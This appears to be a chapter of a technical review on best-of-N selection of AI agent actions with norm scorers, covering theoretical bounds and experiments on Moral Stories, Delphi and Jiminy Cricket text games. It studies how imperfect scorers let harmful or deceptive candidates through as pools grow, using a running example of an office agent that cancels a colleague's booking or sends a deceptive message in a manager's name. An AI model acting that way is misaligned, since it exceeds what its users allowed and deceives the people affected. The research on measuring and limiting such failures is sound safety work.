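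Long free-text replies can meet that condition, but short agent actions often don't. In the researchers' counterexample, the generator has two equally likely actions, and with ten draws the true divergence is 0.69 nats, about half the bound. More draws can't raise it above log 2, or 0.693 nats. A generator that produces only a few distinct actions behaves similarly, because most of the extra candidates repeat earlier ones.

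Drawing more candidates brings diminishing returns, even when every draw is new and the scorer is perfect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves this for a model in which quality is normally distributed across candidates. In that model, the expected quality of the best of N candidates is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The actual expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000.

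### Bad candidates that pass the filter

Suppose that 80% of candidates are unacceptable, and that a norm scorer with a threshold passes 10% of those and 90% of the acceptable ones. Out of 100 candidates, 8 unacceptable and 18 acceptable ones pass, so 31% of those that pass are unacceptable. This share is the same at any N, because every extra batch of candidates has the same mix.

For an agent that picks a survivor at random, Iyengar derives the exact chance of an acceptable choice:

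S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the chance that a given candidate is acceptable and passes (0.18), and s is the chance that a given candidate passes (0.26). The second factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of choosing an acceptable action therefore cannot exceed the first factor, a/s, which is about 0.69.

A larger pool raises the chance that at least one unacceptable candidate survives. With N candidates, that chance is 1 − 0.92^N, or 8% for one, 57% for ten and 98% for fifty. This matters when forbidden shortcuts also have the best task scores, as cancelling the colleague's booking does. The table compares choosing randomly among survivors with choosing by task score, assuming every unacceptable survivor has a higher task score than every acceptable one. If nothing survives, the agent uses its safe fallback.

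| N | Fallback | Random survivor: acceptable | Random survivor: unacceptable | Best task score: acceptable | Best task score: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| 6 | 16% | 58% | 26% | 44% | 39% |
| 10 | 5% | 66% | 29% | 39% | 57% |
| 50 | 0% | 69% | 31% | 2% | 98% |

Even if the agent chooses at random among the candidates that pass the scorer, sampling ten candidates instead of one raises the rate of unacceptable actions from 8% to 29%, because the agent falls back less often. If it chooses by task score, the rate of acceptable actions peaks at N = 6 candidates and is almost zero by N = 50. With a stricter scorer, this decline starts at a larger N. If only 1% of unacceptable candidates pass, the chance that at least one passes is 8% with ten candidates and 33% with fifty. To keep that risk constant as N grows, a developer has to cut the scorer's false-pass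 rate by roughly the same factor.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study a program that draws answers one at a time until a verifier, a scorer that only accepts or rejects, accepts one. They show that a weak generator cannot match a strong one by resampling if the strong generator's accuracy on a single draw is higher than the share of the weak generator's accepted answers that are correct. Giving an agent a stronger generator may therefore improve its choices more than sampling any number of actions from the weaker one.

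Their model also explains why an answer accepted on a later attempt is less likely to be correct. Tasks are either easy or hard, and the program does not know which it has. The researchers took their numbers from Llama 3.1 8B on coding problems, where 42% of tasks are hard and a draw is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. On the first attempt, the program accepts a correct answer with probability 0.56 and a wrong one with probability 0.11. If it reaches a second attempt, these probabilities become 0.26 and 0.19, and if it reaches a third, they become 0.15 and 0.21.

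If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should therefore stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the program should not try at all. In the experiments on code, which set the harm of a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When a norm scorer has just rejected several of an agent's candidate actions, the agent is probably in a difficult situation, and its safe fallback may be better than another draw.

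Adding scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the share of good candidates among those accepted when it raises the acceptance rate of bad candidates by a larger factor than that of good ones. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of bad answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of bad answers, while a large majority vote accepts 60%, because it always accepts the first group. If 40% of all answers are good and the judges always agree about those, voting lowers the share of good answers among those accepted from 56% to 50%. Real judges can also share errors, and on one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On a set of difficult science questions, however, extra judge calls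 did help.

### When taking the highest score backfires

Many agents take the highest-scoring candidate without applying a threshold. The scorer's average error rate then matters less than its errors among the highest scores. Suppose the generator writes a certain harmful action once in 1,000 draws, and the scorer mistakenly gives it the highest possible score. A pool of four candidates contains that action 0.4% of the time, but a pool of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time, and best-of-N then chooses it. A test on 200 ordinary draws would probably miss the error.

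Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins as N grows, even if its mean is lower. When correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at roughly

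N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, c stands for correct and w for wrong. With means of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, N* is 90. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2.5 instead, N* is about 7. The formula is only a first approximation for large N, but it suggests that the safe pool size is very sensitive to how much the bad candidates' scores vary. Those scores could vary a lot in the meeting-room case, where a norm scorer might rate a blunt cancellation very low and a courteous message in a manager's name very high.

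*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves results without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The results assume independent draws, a true score between 0 and some maximum (1 here), and a scorer whose root-mean-square error on the generator's own draws is ε. They also use a coverage coefficient, C, which measures how hard it is to reach a better target behaviour from the generator. C is the average, over actions drawn from the target, of the target's probability divided by the generator's. If the target is the generator restricted to its good actions, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the generator draws a good action. A generator with p = 0.2 therefore has C = 5. C is infinite if the target includes an action the generator never proposes.

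Ignoring constant factors, and for N larger than a multiple of C · log(1/ε), they show that best-of-N falls short of the target's true score by at most about

C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε.

The first term is the loss from having too few candidates, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from scorer errors, and it grows with N because selection can make an overrated action up to N times as likely. The mean squared error on chosen actions is therefore at most N · ε², and the typical error is at most √N · ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the typical error is 0.2 for four candidates and 0.5 for twenty-five.

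The researchers also construct cases in which the loss grows like √N · ε. In the worst cases, best-of-N has a loss of order ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, while a better method could achieve order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The difference nearly disappears if no action is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the target as under the generator. A target that keeps only the good actions meets this condition, since it makes each of them 1/p times as likely. Best-of-N may therefore be close to optimal when actions are simply good or bad, but the developer still has to find the right N.

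No selection method can rule out losses when coverage is poor and the scorer makes errors. Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, every method has a worst case in which it loses at least a quarter of √C · ε. With p = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1. A scorer of the same accuracy can do more damage when good proposals are rarer.

### Selecting more cautiously

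The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favour an action:

1. The program draws N candidates, scores each one and chooses a cut-off λ so that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the pool equals 1. The developer sets β, and a larger value means more caution.
2. It draws fresh candidates one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β).
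3. It returns the first candidate it accepts. If it accepts none of N, it returns one more draw unchecked.

An action's probability can now rise by a factor of at most (1 − λ)/β, however large N is. Suppose the generator writes the four meeting-room actions equally often, and each action's score is its task score times its norm score: 0.51 for C, 0.24 for B, 0.09 for A and 0.05 for D. With β = 0.05, the method always chooses C. With β = 0.1, it chooses C 84% of the time and B, the deceptive message, 16% of the time. Trusting the scorer less brings the agent closer to the generator, which is undesirable if the bad actions come from the generator. For an agent, it would be sensible to discard clearly unacceptable candidates first and to replace the unchecked draw in step 3 with a safe fallback.

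With the best β, the loss is of order √C · ε, which is within a constant factor of the lower limit for any method, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. However, choosing that β requires knowing C and ε. The method also needs N to be at least of order √C / ε. For C = 25 and ε = 0.1, that is 50 candidates before including constants and logarithms, far more than the four in Pham and colleagues' agent.

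Yano and colleagues instead stop drawing candidates early. Their program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, takes the one with the higher mean to be the scores of correct answers, and stops once the number of draws passes the estimated N*. It needs no labels, but it draws at least 32 candidates before it checks whether to stop. It also relies on correct answers scoring higher on average, so it would fail with a norm scorer that systematically scores polite deception above plain honesty.

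### Choices that follow one another

These theorems concern a single decision, but an agent makes many. The first assumption to check is that the candidates are independent draws. Candidates that a model writes as a list, or that beam search produces, are not, so (1 − p)^N cannot be used to calculate their coverage. The N-fold bound does not need independence. It requires only that each draw, taken alone, has the generator's usual probabilities, as it does in temperature sampling. A list does not meet this requirement, so it may include an action that repeated sampling would almost never produce.

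Independence between steps matters too. In the example where p is 0.4 in half the situations and 0 in the rest, a pool of ten contains a good action about half the time. If each step of a ten-step task falls into one half or the other at random, all ten pools contain a good action in only about 0.1% of tasks. If all the steps of a task fall into the same half, this happens in 47% of tasks. The average coverage per step is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict how many tasks the agent will complete acceptably.

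The limits on how far selection can shift behaviour also loosen with each step. If selection can make an action at most N times as likely at each step, it can make a sequence of T actions up to N^T times as likely, and the bounds on divergence add up. With ten candidates per step, a sequence of five actions can become up to 100,000 times as likely, and the divergence over ten steps can reach 14 nats. The agent can therefore reach good plans that the generator would hardly ever write in one go, but a scorer's errors can also lead it into equally rare bad ones. The theorem of Huang and colleagues still applies at each step, with that step's values of C and ε. But a developer who measured ε in ordinary situations would not know its value in the unusual situations that earlier selections had led to.

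Selecting step by step still has a large advantage over selecting among complete plans. If each of ten steps is good half the time, independently, only one complete plan in 1,024 is good throughout, while finding a good option at each step takes about two draws per step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in general terms, but it also shows that step-by-step selection needs a scorer for unfinished sequences and that small errors in that scorer can accumulate.

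In the first example, a program writes sequences of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is an even spread over all sequences without *c*. The scorer correctly rejects *c* but overrates every sequence that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the program picks *a* 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 steps this gives about 240 extra *a*'s, nearly five times the ordinary random variation. Over 100 steps it gives two or three, less than the random variation. The sequences never contain *c*, so the error skews the mix of permitted sequences but doesn't break the rule. For agents that take a few dozen steps, such slight errors are probably not the main danger.

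Their second example is more worrying for agents. The scorer is accurate but one step late, so its score for a sequence ignores the latest action. All candidates for the next step therefore get the same score, and selecting among them does not change the generator's behaviour. An office assistant would have this problem if its norm scorer could detect a deceptive message only after the colleague had replied.

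A late score shows whether the previous step was a mistake, so Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the program go back. At each move, the program stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it makes a weighted random choice between deleting the last step and adding a new one. The weight for deleting is the scorer's value for the current sequence, and the weight for each new step is the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the scorer's value for the longer sequence. If the scorer is exact for complete sequences and always within a constant factor of the truth for partial ones, the distribution of finished sequences can be made as close to the target as the developer wants. For a sequence of H steps, the number of moves grows roughly as H², and the program may have to repeat the whole process about H times before it ends on a complete sequence.

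An agent can use this method while drafting a plan, or in a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Once the agent has sent a message in a manager's name, deleting that step from the plan does not unsend the message. For actions that can't be undone, the norm scorer has to detect the error before the agent acts, using only the information available at that point.

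## Experiments in which people judged the selected actions

Reranking raises the average score of the chosen actions even when the scorer is wrong, because the program picks the action with the highest score. To find out whether the actions themselves improve, researchers need judges who had no part in the selection. In an early and clear test for *Moral Stories*, Emelin and colleagues had people rate the actions that a classifier had ranked first.

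### Ranking ten sampled actions

Each of the 12,000 stories contains a norm, a situation, an intention, two contrasting actions and the consequence of each action. In one story, Jan wants a dog, and the norm is that it's good to rescue an animal. Jan gets a dog either by adopting from the county shelter, which saves the dog's life, or by buying from a puppy mill. The researchers told the crowd workers to avoid words such as "steal" when describing the actions, because these would reveal which action broke the norm.

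The generator was BART, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the stories. It received the norm, the situation and the intention, plus a marker for the kind of action to write, norm-following or norm-breaking. The test stories had the norms least like those in the rest of the dataset. Selection took three steps:

1. BART wrote ten actions by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.
2. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa read each action together with the norm, situation and intention, and estimated the probability that it was of the requested kind.
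3. The program returned the action with the highest probability.

The classifier labeled 93% of human-written actions correctly, compared with 84% when it saw only the action, although some of its accuracy came from surface wording.

Workers who had written many good stories then rated 200 outputs from each method, with three workers per output. They judged whether the action was coherent, whether it fulfilled the intention, and whether it followed or broke the norm as requested. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

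| Method | Intention | Norm, all requests | Norm-following requests | Norm-breaking requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| One sample, given the human-written consequence | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Ranking ten samples | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Abductive refinement | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Ranking raised agreement with the norm from 0.66 to 0.83, and the fourth method, which the next part explains, raised it to 0.89. With 200 outputs, chance alone would typically move each of these ratings by about 0.03 or less, so the gain from ranking is well beyond chance, but the further rise to 0.89 is less certain. ROUGE-L, an automatic measure that compares the wording with the human-written action, reflected little of this improvement, rising only from 28.4 to 29.2 with ranking.

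Fulfilment of the intention hardly changed, even though the program chose by norm score alone, which usually favours the action that does least. This is probably because BART was trained on actions that all fulfil the intention, so few of the actions it proposed would have amounted to doing nothing. An agent whose pool includes such an option may not get the same result.

The ratings also suggest that coverage may have varied between stories. For norm-following requests, a single sample had an average rating of 0.69. If every story had offered the same 69% chance of a good action, all ten samples would have been bad in about one story in 100,000. But the average rating after ranking was only 0.86, so either some stories had a far lower chance of a good action than others, or the classifier ranked bad actions above good ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require ratings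 of all ten candidates, and the workers rated only the selected actions.

### Abductive refinement and the missing leash

Abductive reasoning works back from an outcome to something that could have brought it about. Emelin and colleagues used it to write a second pool of actions:

1. The program samples and ranks ten actions as before, and keeps the best one.
2. Another generator writes ten possible consequences of that action, and a classifier ranks them by plausibility.
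3. A third generator receives the story's context and the best consequence, and writes ten new actions that fit them.
4. A classifier ranks the new actions, and the program returns the top one. The original ten are no longer in the running.

The story of James, who should keep his dog on a leash, shows what the second pool can add. From the first pool, the classifier chose a short walk without a leash, which would also tire the dog less than the long walks in BART's unranked attempt. After refinement, James gets a leash and uses it on a long walk.

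The paper prints only the selected actions, but probably none of the first ten candidates mentioned a leash. The classifier was given the norm and was usually right, so it would likely have ranked a leashed walk above a short one. If so, an oracle scorer would also have failed, and only new candidates could have helped. A spelling mistake in the dataset may have contributed. The norm is written as keeping pets "on a leech", and when asked for a norm-breaking action, BART wrote that James put the dog on a leech.

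In another story, Stacy wants to get rid of leftover party food, and the norm is to be kind to the less fortunate. In a single sample, she puts out a plate of leftovers and asks for donations. Ranking selected an action in which she offers the food to a food bank. Refinement produced much the same action, so this story did not need a second pool.

It is harder to say why refinement did better on average. Knowing a consequence seems to help the generator, since the rating of a single sample for norm-following requests rose from 0.69 to 0.78 when the generator was given the human-written consequence. But refinement also uses a different classifier, which sees the consequence as well as the action. That classifier was 99% accurate on human-written stories, largely because workers had paired good actions with pleasant consequences. All ten new actions come with the same consequence, so the classifier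 can't use this cue to distinguish them, and the 99% overstates how well it can rank them.

Choosing among samples can work better than rewriting a draft. When the task was to write a plausible consequence instead of an action, the best-ranked of ten samples received a plausibility rating of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a single draft rewritten after a classifier had labelled it plausible or implausible. Emelin and colleagues attribute the difference to starting from a single draft, which limited exploration. The method for refining actions avoided this problem by generating ten new actions.

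### The same ranking can pick the worst action

The headline figures average two opposite requests. Ranking raised the rating from 0.69 to 0.86 for norm-following requests and from 0.62 to 0.80 for norm-breaking ones. The program changed only which class probability it maximised. In the example about Stacy's leftovers, the action selected for the norm-breaking request has her throw the food into the garbage disposal. A selection step therefore does not by itself favour acceptable actions, and anyone who can reverse the norm score can use it to find the most objectionable candidate.

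Even before ranking, BART was somewhat better at good behaviour than at bad, on both the norm (0.69 against 0.62) and the intention (0.85 against 0.76). The gap on the norm is small enough to be chance, but a larger one appeared when the models wrote consequences. The researchers suggest that language models have a "moral positivity bias", because most of the interactions in their training text follow the usual rules of conduct. This bias helps an agent that is trying to behave well, since it raises the share of acceptable candidates. It is little guide to situations where the usual way to get something done is itself inconsiderate.

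### Steering a story with Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tested selection over several steps by using Delphi to steer a story generator. The generator, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on five-sentence stories, received the opening sentence and wrote the other four. Delphi scored each possible continuation together with the story so far. If several scored above 0.999, the program chose among them at random to keep the stories varied.

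The comparison included beam search and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Both are ordinary ways of writing the story without a scorer. A third alternative used the same selection procedure but replaced Delphi with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text sounds. For each method, three people rated each of 100 stories on qualities such as care and fairness, and on whether events turned out well for the characters. They were not asked directly whether a story was moral.

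| Quality rated | Delphi | Sentiment | Beam search | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Effect on characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Language | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 55.0 |

Delphi had the highest score on all five social measures, with no real loss in language quality. Its lead over the sentiment classifier was statistically significant for care, fairness and the effect on characters, but not for loyalty or sanctity. On care and the effect on characters, the sentiment classifier achieved about half of Delphi's gain over beam search. So a good part of the improvement came from choosing cheerful sentences, which takes no knowledge of norms.

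In one pair of stories, Craig, who plays darts, enters a tournament. The Delphi and beam-search versions are word for word the same up to that point. With Delphi he wins, and with beam search he loses every match and gives up darts, though losing isn't immoral. In another story, Javier wants to play handball with the neighbourhood children. With Delphi he asks his parents, and "They said yes." A story generator can write the parents' answer, but an agent can only ask. When people rate whole stories, the selector therefore gets credit for good luck as well as good conduct. Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi's scores in text games, which remove that advantage because the game determines what follows an action.

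### When the judges disagree

The average ratings in *Moral Stories* reflect the views of a fairly similar group of people. Of the dataset's 130 contributors, 98.5% lived in the United States and 77% were white. The raters came from this group, and the classifier was trained on the group's stories, so the experiment measured agreement within one community.

In *InterSocialBench*, a more recent study of choices from fixed lists, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded the disagreement. They described 210 household situations to 100 people, in Chinese, and listed actions a companion robot could take in each. Participants marked actions as appropriate or inappropriate and picked the one they would want first. The researchers also had seven language models choose, each under 16 different personality descriptions, and counted the choices as votes.

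Participants called the action with the most votes from GPT-5.6-sol inappropriate in 11.7% of judgments and appropriate in 81.5%. An action chosen at random from the list would have been inappropriate in 37.3%. Choosing the available action that people had favoured most in other situations raised that figure to 44.7%, so a norm score that ignores the situation can be worse than using no score.

GPT-5.6-sol's top action matched a participant's own first choice 41.0% of the time. The most popular action in each situation, which can be known only after asking everybody, matched 49.1%, the highest rate possible when one action is chosen per situation. In one situation, a robot had a low battery and a task due in 25 minutes. Twelve of 17 people thought it appropriate for the robot to keep someone quiet company, but only one made that their first choice. A norm score meant to rule out bad actions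 can do that well and still be a poor guide to what a particular person would like.

Individual participants were also inconsistent. The questionnaire showed each participant one situation twice, and 56 of 99 changed their first choice. Xu and colleagues caution that a single repeat isn't enough to distinguish inattention from a real change of mind. Either way, small differences between selection methods on ratings like these deserve little weight.

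One response is to give each user a separate norm score. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) use a method from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, to predict how a particular person would rate each candidate action in a scene. This improved agreement with the annotators on two datasets about robots around people. A personal score helps only if the candidates include an action that the person would accept. The models in *InterSocialBench* may not offer enough variety for this. Even with different personality descriptions, they made between 2.1 and 3.5 distinct choices per situation, while an equal number of people made 4.7. An agent that relied on personality prompts to vary its proposals would probably miss some actions that people favour.

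### From a written action to an executed one

Ratings of written actions are good evidence about whether the selector picks sentences that people find more acceptable, but weaker evidence about agents. BART and GPT-2 are also very weak models by current standards, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what a selector would add to a modern generator.

*Moral Stories* gave both the generator and the classifier the relevant norm, but an office assistant usually has to work out that people don't cancel each other's bookings. Emelin and colleagues tested part of that skill by giving a model two contrasting actions and having it write the norm that explained the difference. Raters found the norm relevant about 71% of the time, or 74% when the model was also given the situation and the consequences. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for planners in simulated household and public scenes, found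 low compliance when the planners received no hint of the norm. When a reranker isn't given the norm, its generator may not propose the considerate action, and its norm scorer may not recognize why that action is better.

An action can also sound considerate and useful but be impossible to carry out. Raters can judge feasibility to some extent, but only from what the text describes. The design of *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), for example, has people compare model-written and human-written ways out of a dilemma on feasibility as well as moral acceptability.

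James may well have used a leash on his short walk, even though the sentence didn't mention one. The opposite error, approving an action whose description leaves out a problem, is more serious for an agent. Someone who reads "ask the colleague to swap" will probably approve without knowing whether the assistant wrote to the right colleague or took the room before she answered.

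## Experiments in text games

In most text adventure games, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open case" and reads what happens. An agent playing one of these games needs a generator to propose commands. Other games offer a menu of choices that a writer prepared, so if every choice is bad, the generator did not cause this. In both kinds of game, researchers can count an agent's points and harmful acts without asking anyone to rate a sentence.

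### Thirty commands from GPT-2

CALM (Contextual Action Language Model) is the generator behind most of the experiments with typed commands. Yao and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 games. They left out the games they used for testing. At each turn, their agent works as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads the last two descriptions and the command between them, and writes 30 commands by beam search.
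2. A small classifier, which reads the game's replies, drops commands that the game does not accept.
3. A value function, Q, estimates how many future points each remaining command will lead to.
4. The agent draws one command at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q), and sends it to the game.

The value function learns from playing the game, while GPT-2 stays fixed. In the living room in *Zork*, for example, the player sees a trophy case, a rug and a door nailed shut. GPT-2's proposals include "east", "open case" and "move rug". The best command is "move rug", because it uncovers a trap door.

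The researchers followed expert walkthroughs of 28 games and, at each step, compared GPT-2's proposals with all the valid commands (those that the game understands and that change something). The top 15 proposals contained about 30% of the valid commands, and the top 30 contained about 40%. An agent needs only one good command, not all the valid ones, so the effect of pool size on the agent's score is a better guide than these percentages.

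| Pool | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10 commands | 5.6% |
| 20 commands | 9.6% |
| 30 commands | 9.4% |
| 40 commands | 9.2% |
| 30 commands, random choice | 1.8% |

Most of these figures come from a single run per game, so the differences between 20, 30 and 40 commands mean little. The drop at ten is much larger. Yao and colleagues explain it by the order of the list, in which the most probable commands, mostly stock ones such as "east", come before more specific ones such as "open case with key". With ten commands, GPT-2 did about as well as a far simpler generator that only counts which words follow each other (5.5%).

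Selection also mattered, since random choice scored only 1.8%. An agent with the same kind of value function and the full list of valid commands scored 13.0%, so relying on generated pools lowered the score. But CALM's agent would have averaged 14.7% if it had always repeated its best run from training, so its pools contained better sequences of commands than it learned to choose. In 8 of the 28 games, CALM's agent beat both agents that used the full list. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 had learned from people's transcripts to leave out valid but pointless commands such as "throw egg at sword".

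### A penalty for harmful commands

CALM's agent pursues only points, which are often a poor guide to conduct. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues collected 25 adventure games by the 1980s company Infocom and spent six months marking harmful and helpful acts in the source code. Killing a lizard in one scene earns the player three points. Torturing a princess loses the player ten points, the same penalty as searching a pile of leaves. The researchers labeled 17.2% of the point-earning actions in the expert walkthroughs as immoral.

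Each label has a severity from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. The immorality score is the total severity of all harmful acts towards others in an episode of up to 100 commands. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns.

Their filter subtracts a fixed penalty of 10 from the value Q of any command whose estimated immorality is above a threshold. Because the agent samples commands in proportion to exp(Q), the penalty divides a command's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The immorality estimate comes from a RoBERTa classifier that the researchers trained on the everyday judgments in ETHICS. Its only input is the word "I" followed by the command, so "I take watch" gets the same score whether the watch belongs to the player or to a murdered man. The researchers set the threshold so that it flags 10% of harmless commands.

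| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM with an untrained value function | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the RoBERTa filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with an oracle filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The filter cut immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and left completion almost unchanged. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, probably because it was calculated as a percentage of 1.90 instead of 3.13. The paper appears to make the same mistake when it describes a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% instead of 26%. Two games, *Moonmist* and *Starcross*, account for about half of the average reduction. Across the other 23 games, the filter cut immorality by about a quarter.

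An agent that picked roughly at random from CALM's proposals had an immorality score of 2.75. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from GPT-2's proposals, and little from learning to earn points.

Immorality fell to 0.13 when an oracle scorer that used the games' own labels replaced the classifier. The generator and the selection rule stayed the same, so the classifier's mistakes probably explain nearly all the harm that its filter let through. Given a harmful and a harmless command from CALM, the classifier rated the harmful one as worse only 72.5% of the time.

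Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.13 to situations that CALM could not avoid. If every proposal is harmful, each score drops by 10 and the ranking stays the same. The agent can also take a harmful action when some proposals are harmless. If the game does not recognize a command, the agent tries the next best one, and the only command that works may be harmful.

These situations occur mostly in a few games. *Witness*, *Border Zone* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* account for about 60% of the harm that remained with the oracle. The oracle filter reduced immorality only from 1.85 to 1.06 in *Witness*, but brought it to zero in three other games. An average of 0.13 is therefore a poor guide to how often the generator will leave an agent without a good option in a particular game.

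All these agents also played very poorly, earning less than 4% of the available points on average. They scored mostly near the start of an episode and seldom reached the puzzles that require theft or violence. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality score of 14.12. The agents' nearly equal completion rates therefore do not show that a good player could avoid harm without losing points. The set of games, known as *Jiminy Cricket*, remained hard for later agents of this type. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which compares agents with different personality traits, leaves 10 of the 25 games out of its main results because every type of agent failed to score in over 90% of attempts.

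Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a graded penalty, which subtracts ten times the classifier's score from Q. It did worse on both measures, with an immorality score of 2.42 and completion of 3.08%. They attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores. Two harmless commands with scores of 0.05 and 0.25 receive penalties that differ by 2, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about seven, while a threshold ignores such differences.

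Another approach was to train the agent by subtracting 0.5 from its reward after every harmful act. With oracle labels, this left immorality at 1.26, almost ten times as high as with the oracle filter. One advantage of a reward is that it can reflect consequences that the wording of a command does not reveal, but the agent has to cause harm before it can learn from the penalty.

### Retraining the generator

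Ammanabrolu and colleagues changed the proposals instead of filtering them. The generator in their agent, GALAD, is the same size as CALM's and samples 40 commands per turn. They trained it on CALM's transcripts and about 464,000 further examples of valid commands, and used Delphi to judge every example in advance. The training loss for an example is

L = λ · (1 − P(bad)) · L₀,

where L₀ is the usual loss, P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad, and λ is a constant. A command with P(bad) = 0.9 therefore counts a tenth as much as one with P(bad) = 0. During play, the value function chooses among the proposals by expected points alone.

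The researchers compared GALAD with filtered agents on almost the same set of games. Their harm score ignores severity because crowd workers often disagreed with the severity labels. It is therefore lower than the immorality score for the same behaviour.

| Agent | Generator's training data | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no filter | Original | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CALM with the RoBERTa filter | Original | 1.48 | 3.39% |
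| CALM with the RoBERTa filter | Enlarged | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | Enlarged, weighted by Delphi | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a filter | Enlarged, weighted by Delphi | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with an oracle filter | Enlarged, weighted by Delphi | 0.45 | 3.52% |

The most informative comparison is between the two agents with the RoBERTa filter, which differ in the generator's training data. The agent with the enlarged data did 46% more harm. (The paper gives 31.4% because it divides the difference by the higher figure.) Harm rose in 19 of the 25 games. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the training data biased the generator towards harmful commands. One reason may be that the added examples list everything a game allows in a scene, including violence that few players would think of trying. The comparison doesn't include an unfiltered agent with the enlarged data, so we can't tell from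 it how much harm the filter prevented there.

GALAD did less harm than either filtered agent, but the agents differ in norm model as well as method. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and was trained on several datasets, while the RoBERTa classifier is far smaller and was trained only on ETHICS. A filter that used Delphi with the ordinary generator might have narrowed the gap. The paper's headline 25% reduction is in harm per percentage point of completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

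Retraining makes harmful commands rarer but does not remove them. A command that comes up once in 100 draws still appears in about a third of pools of 40, and if it earns points, the value function will favour it. Adding a filter to GALAD to catch these commands did not help. The researchers think that pursuing points and avoiding harm at the same time makes training noisier. Another possible reason is that the filter used a smaller version of Delphi trained on the same judgments, so it may have approved many of the harmful commands that the larger version had let through.

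The oracle filter lowered harm from 1.26 to 0.45, so GALAD's pools often contained a less harmful command that the agent passed over. But on the original immorality score, GALAD with an oracle scored 0.53, compared with 0.13 for CALM with an oracle. This comparison is weak evidence because the two papers differ in their sampling methods and in one of the games, but it doesn't suggest that retraining the generator gave a perfect scorer fewer bad pools.

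Harm was higher with the oracle in four games, including *Zork I*, where it rose from 1.02 to 1.72. An oracle would not rank a harmful command above an equally useful harmless one, so the agent had probably learned to play differently and reached other scenes. The harm that remains with an oracle therefore depends on the scenes that earlier choices led to, as well as on the generator.

### Harm now and harm later

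Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, criticise the fixed penalty because it depends only on the next command and ignores which later commands become available. An innocent step can lead to scenes where almost every option is harmful, and a minor wrong can open a path with less harm overall. A filter that scores each command separately picks the worse path in both cases.

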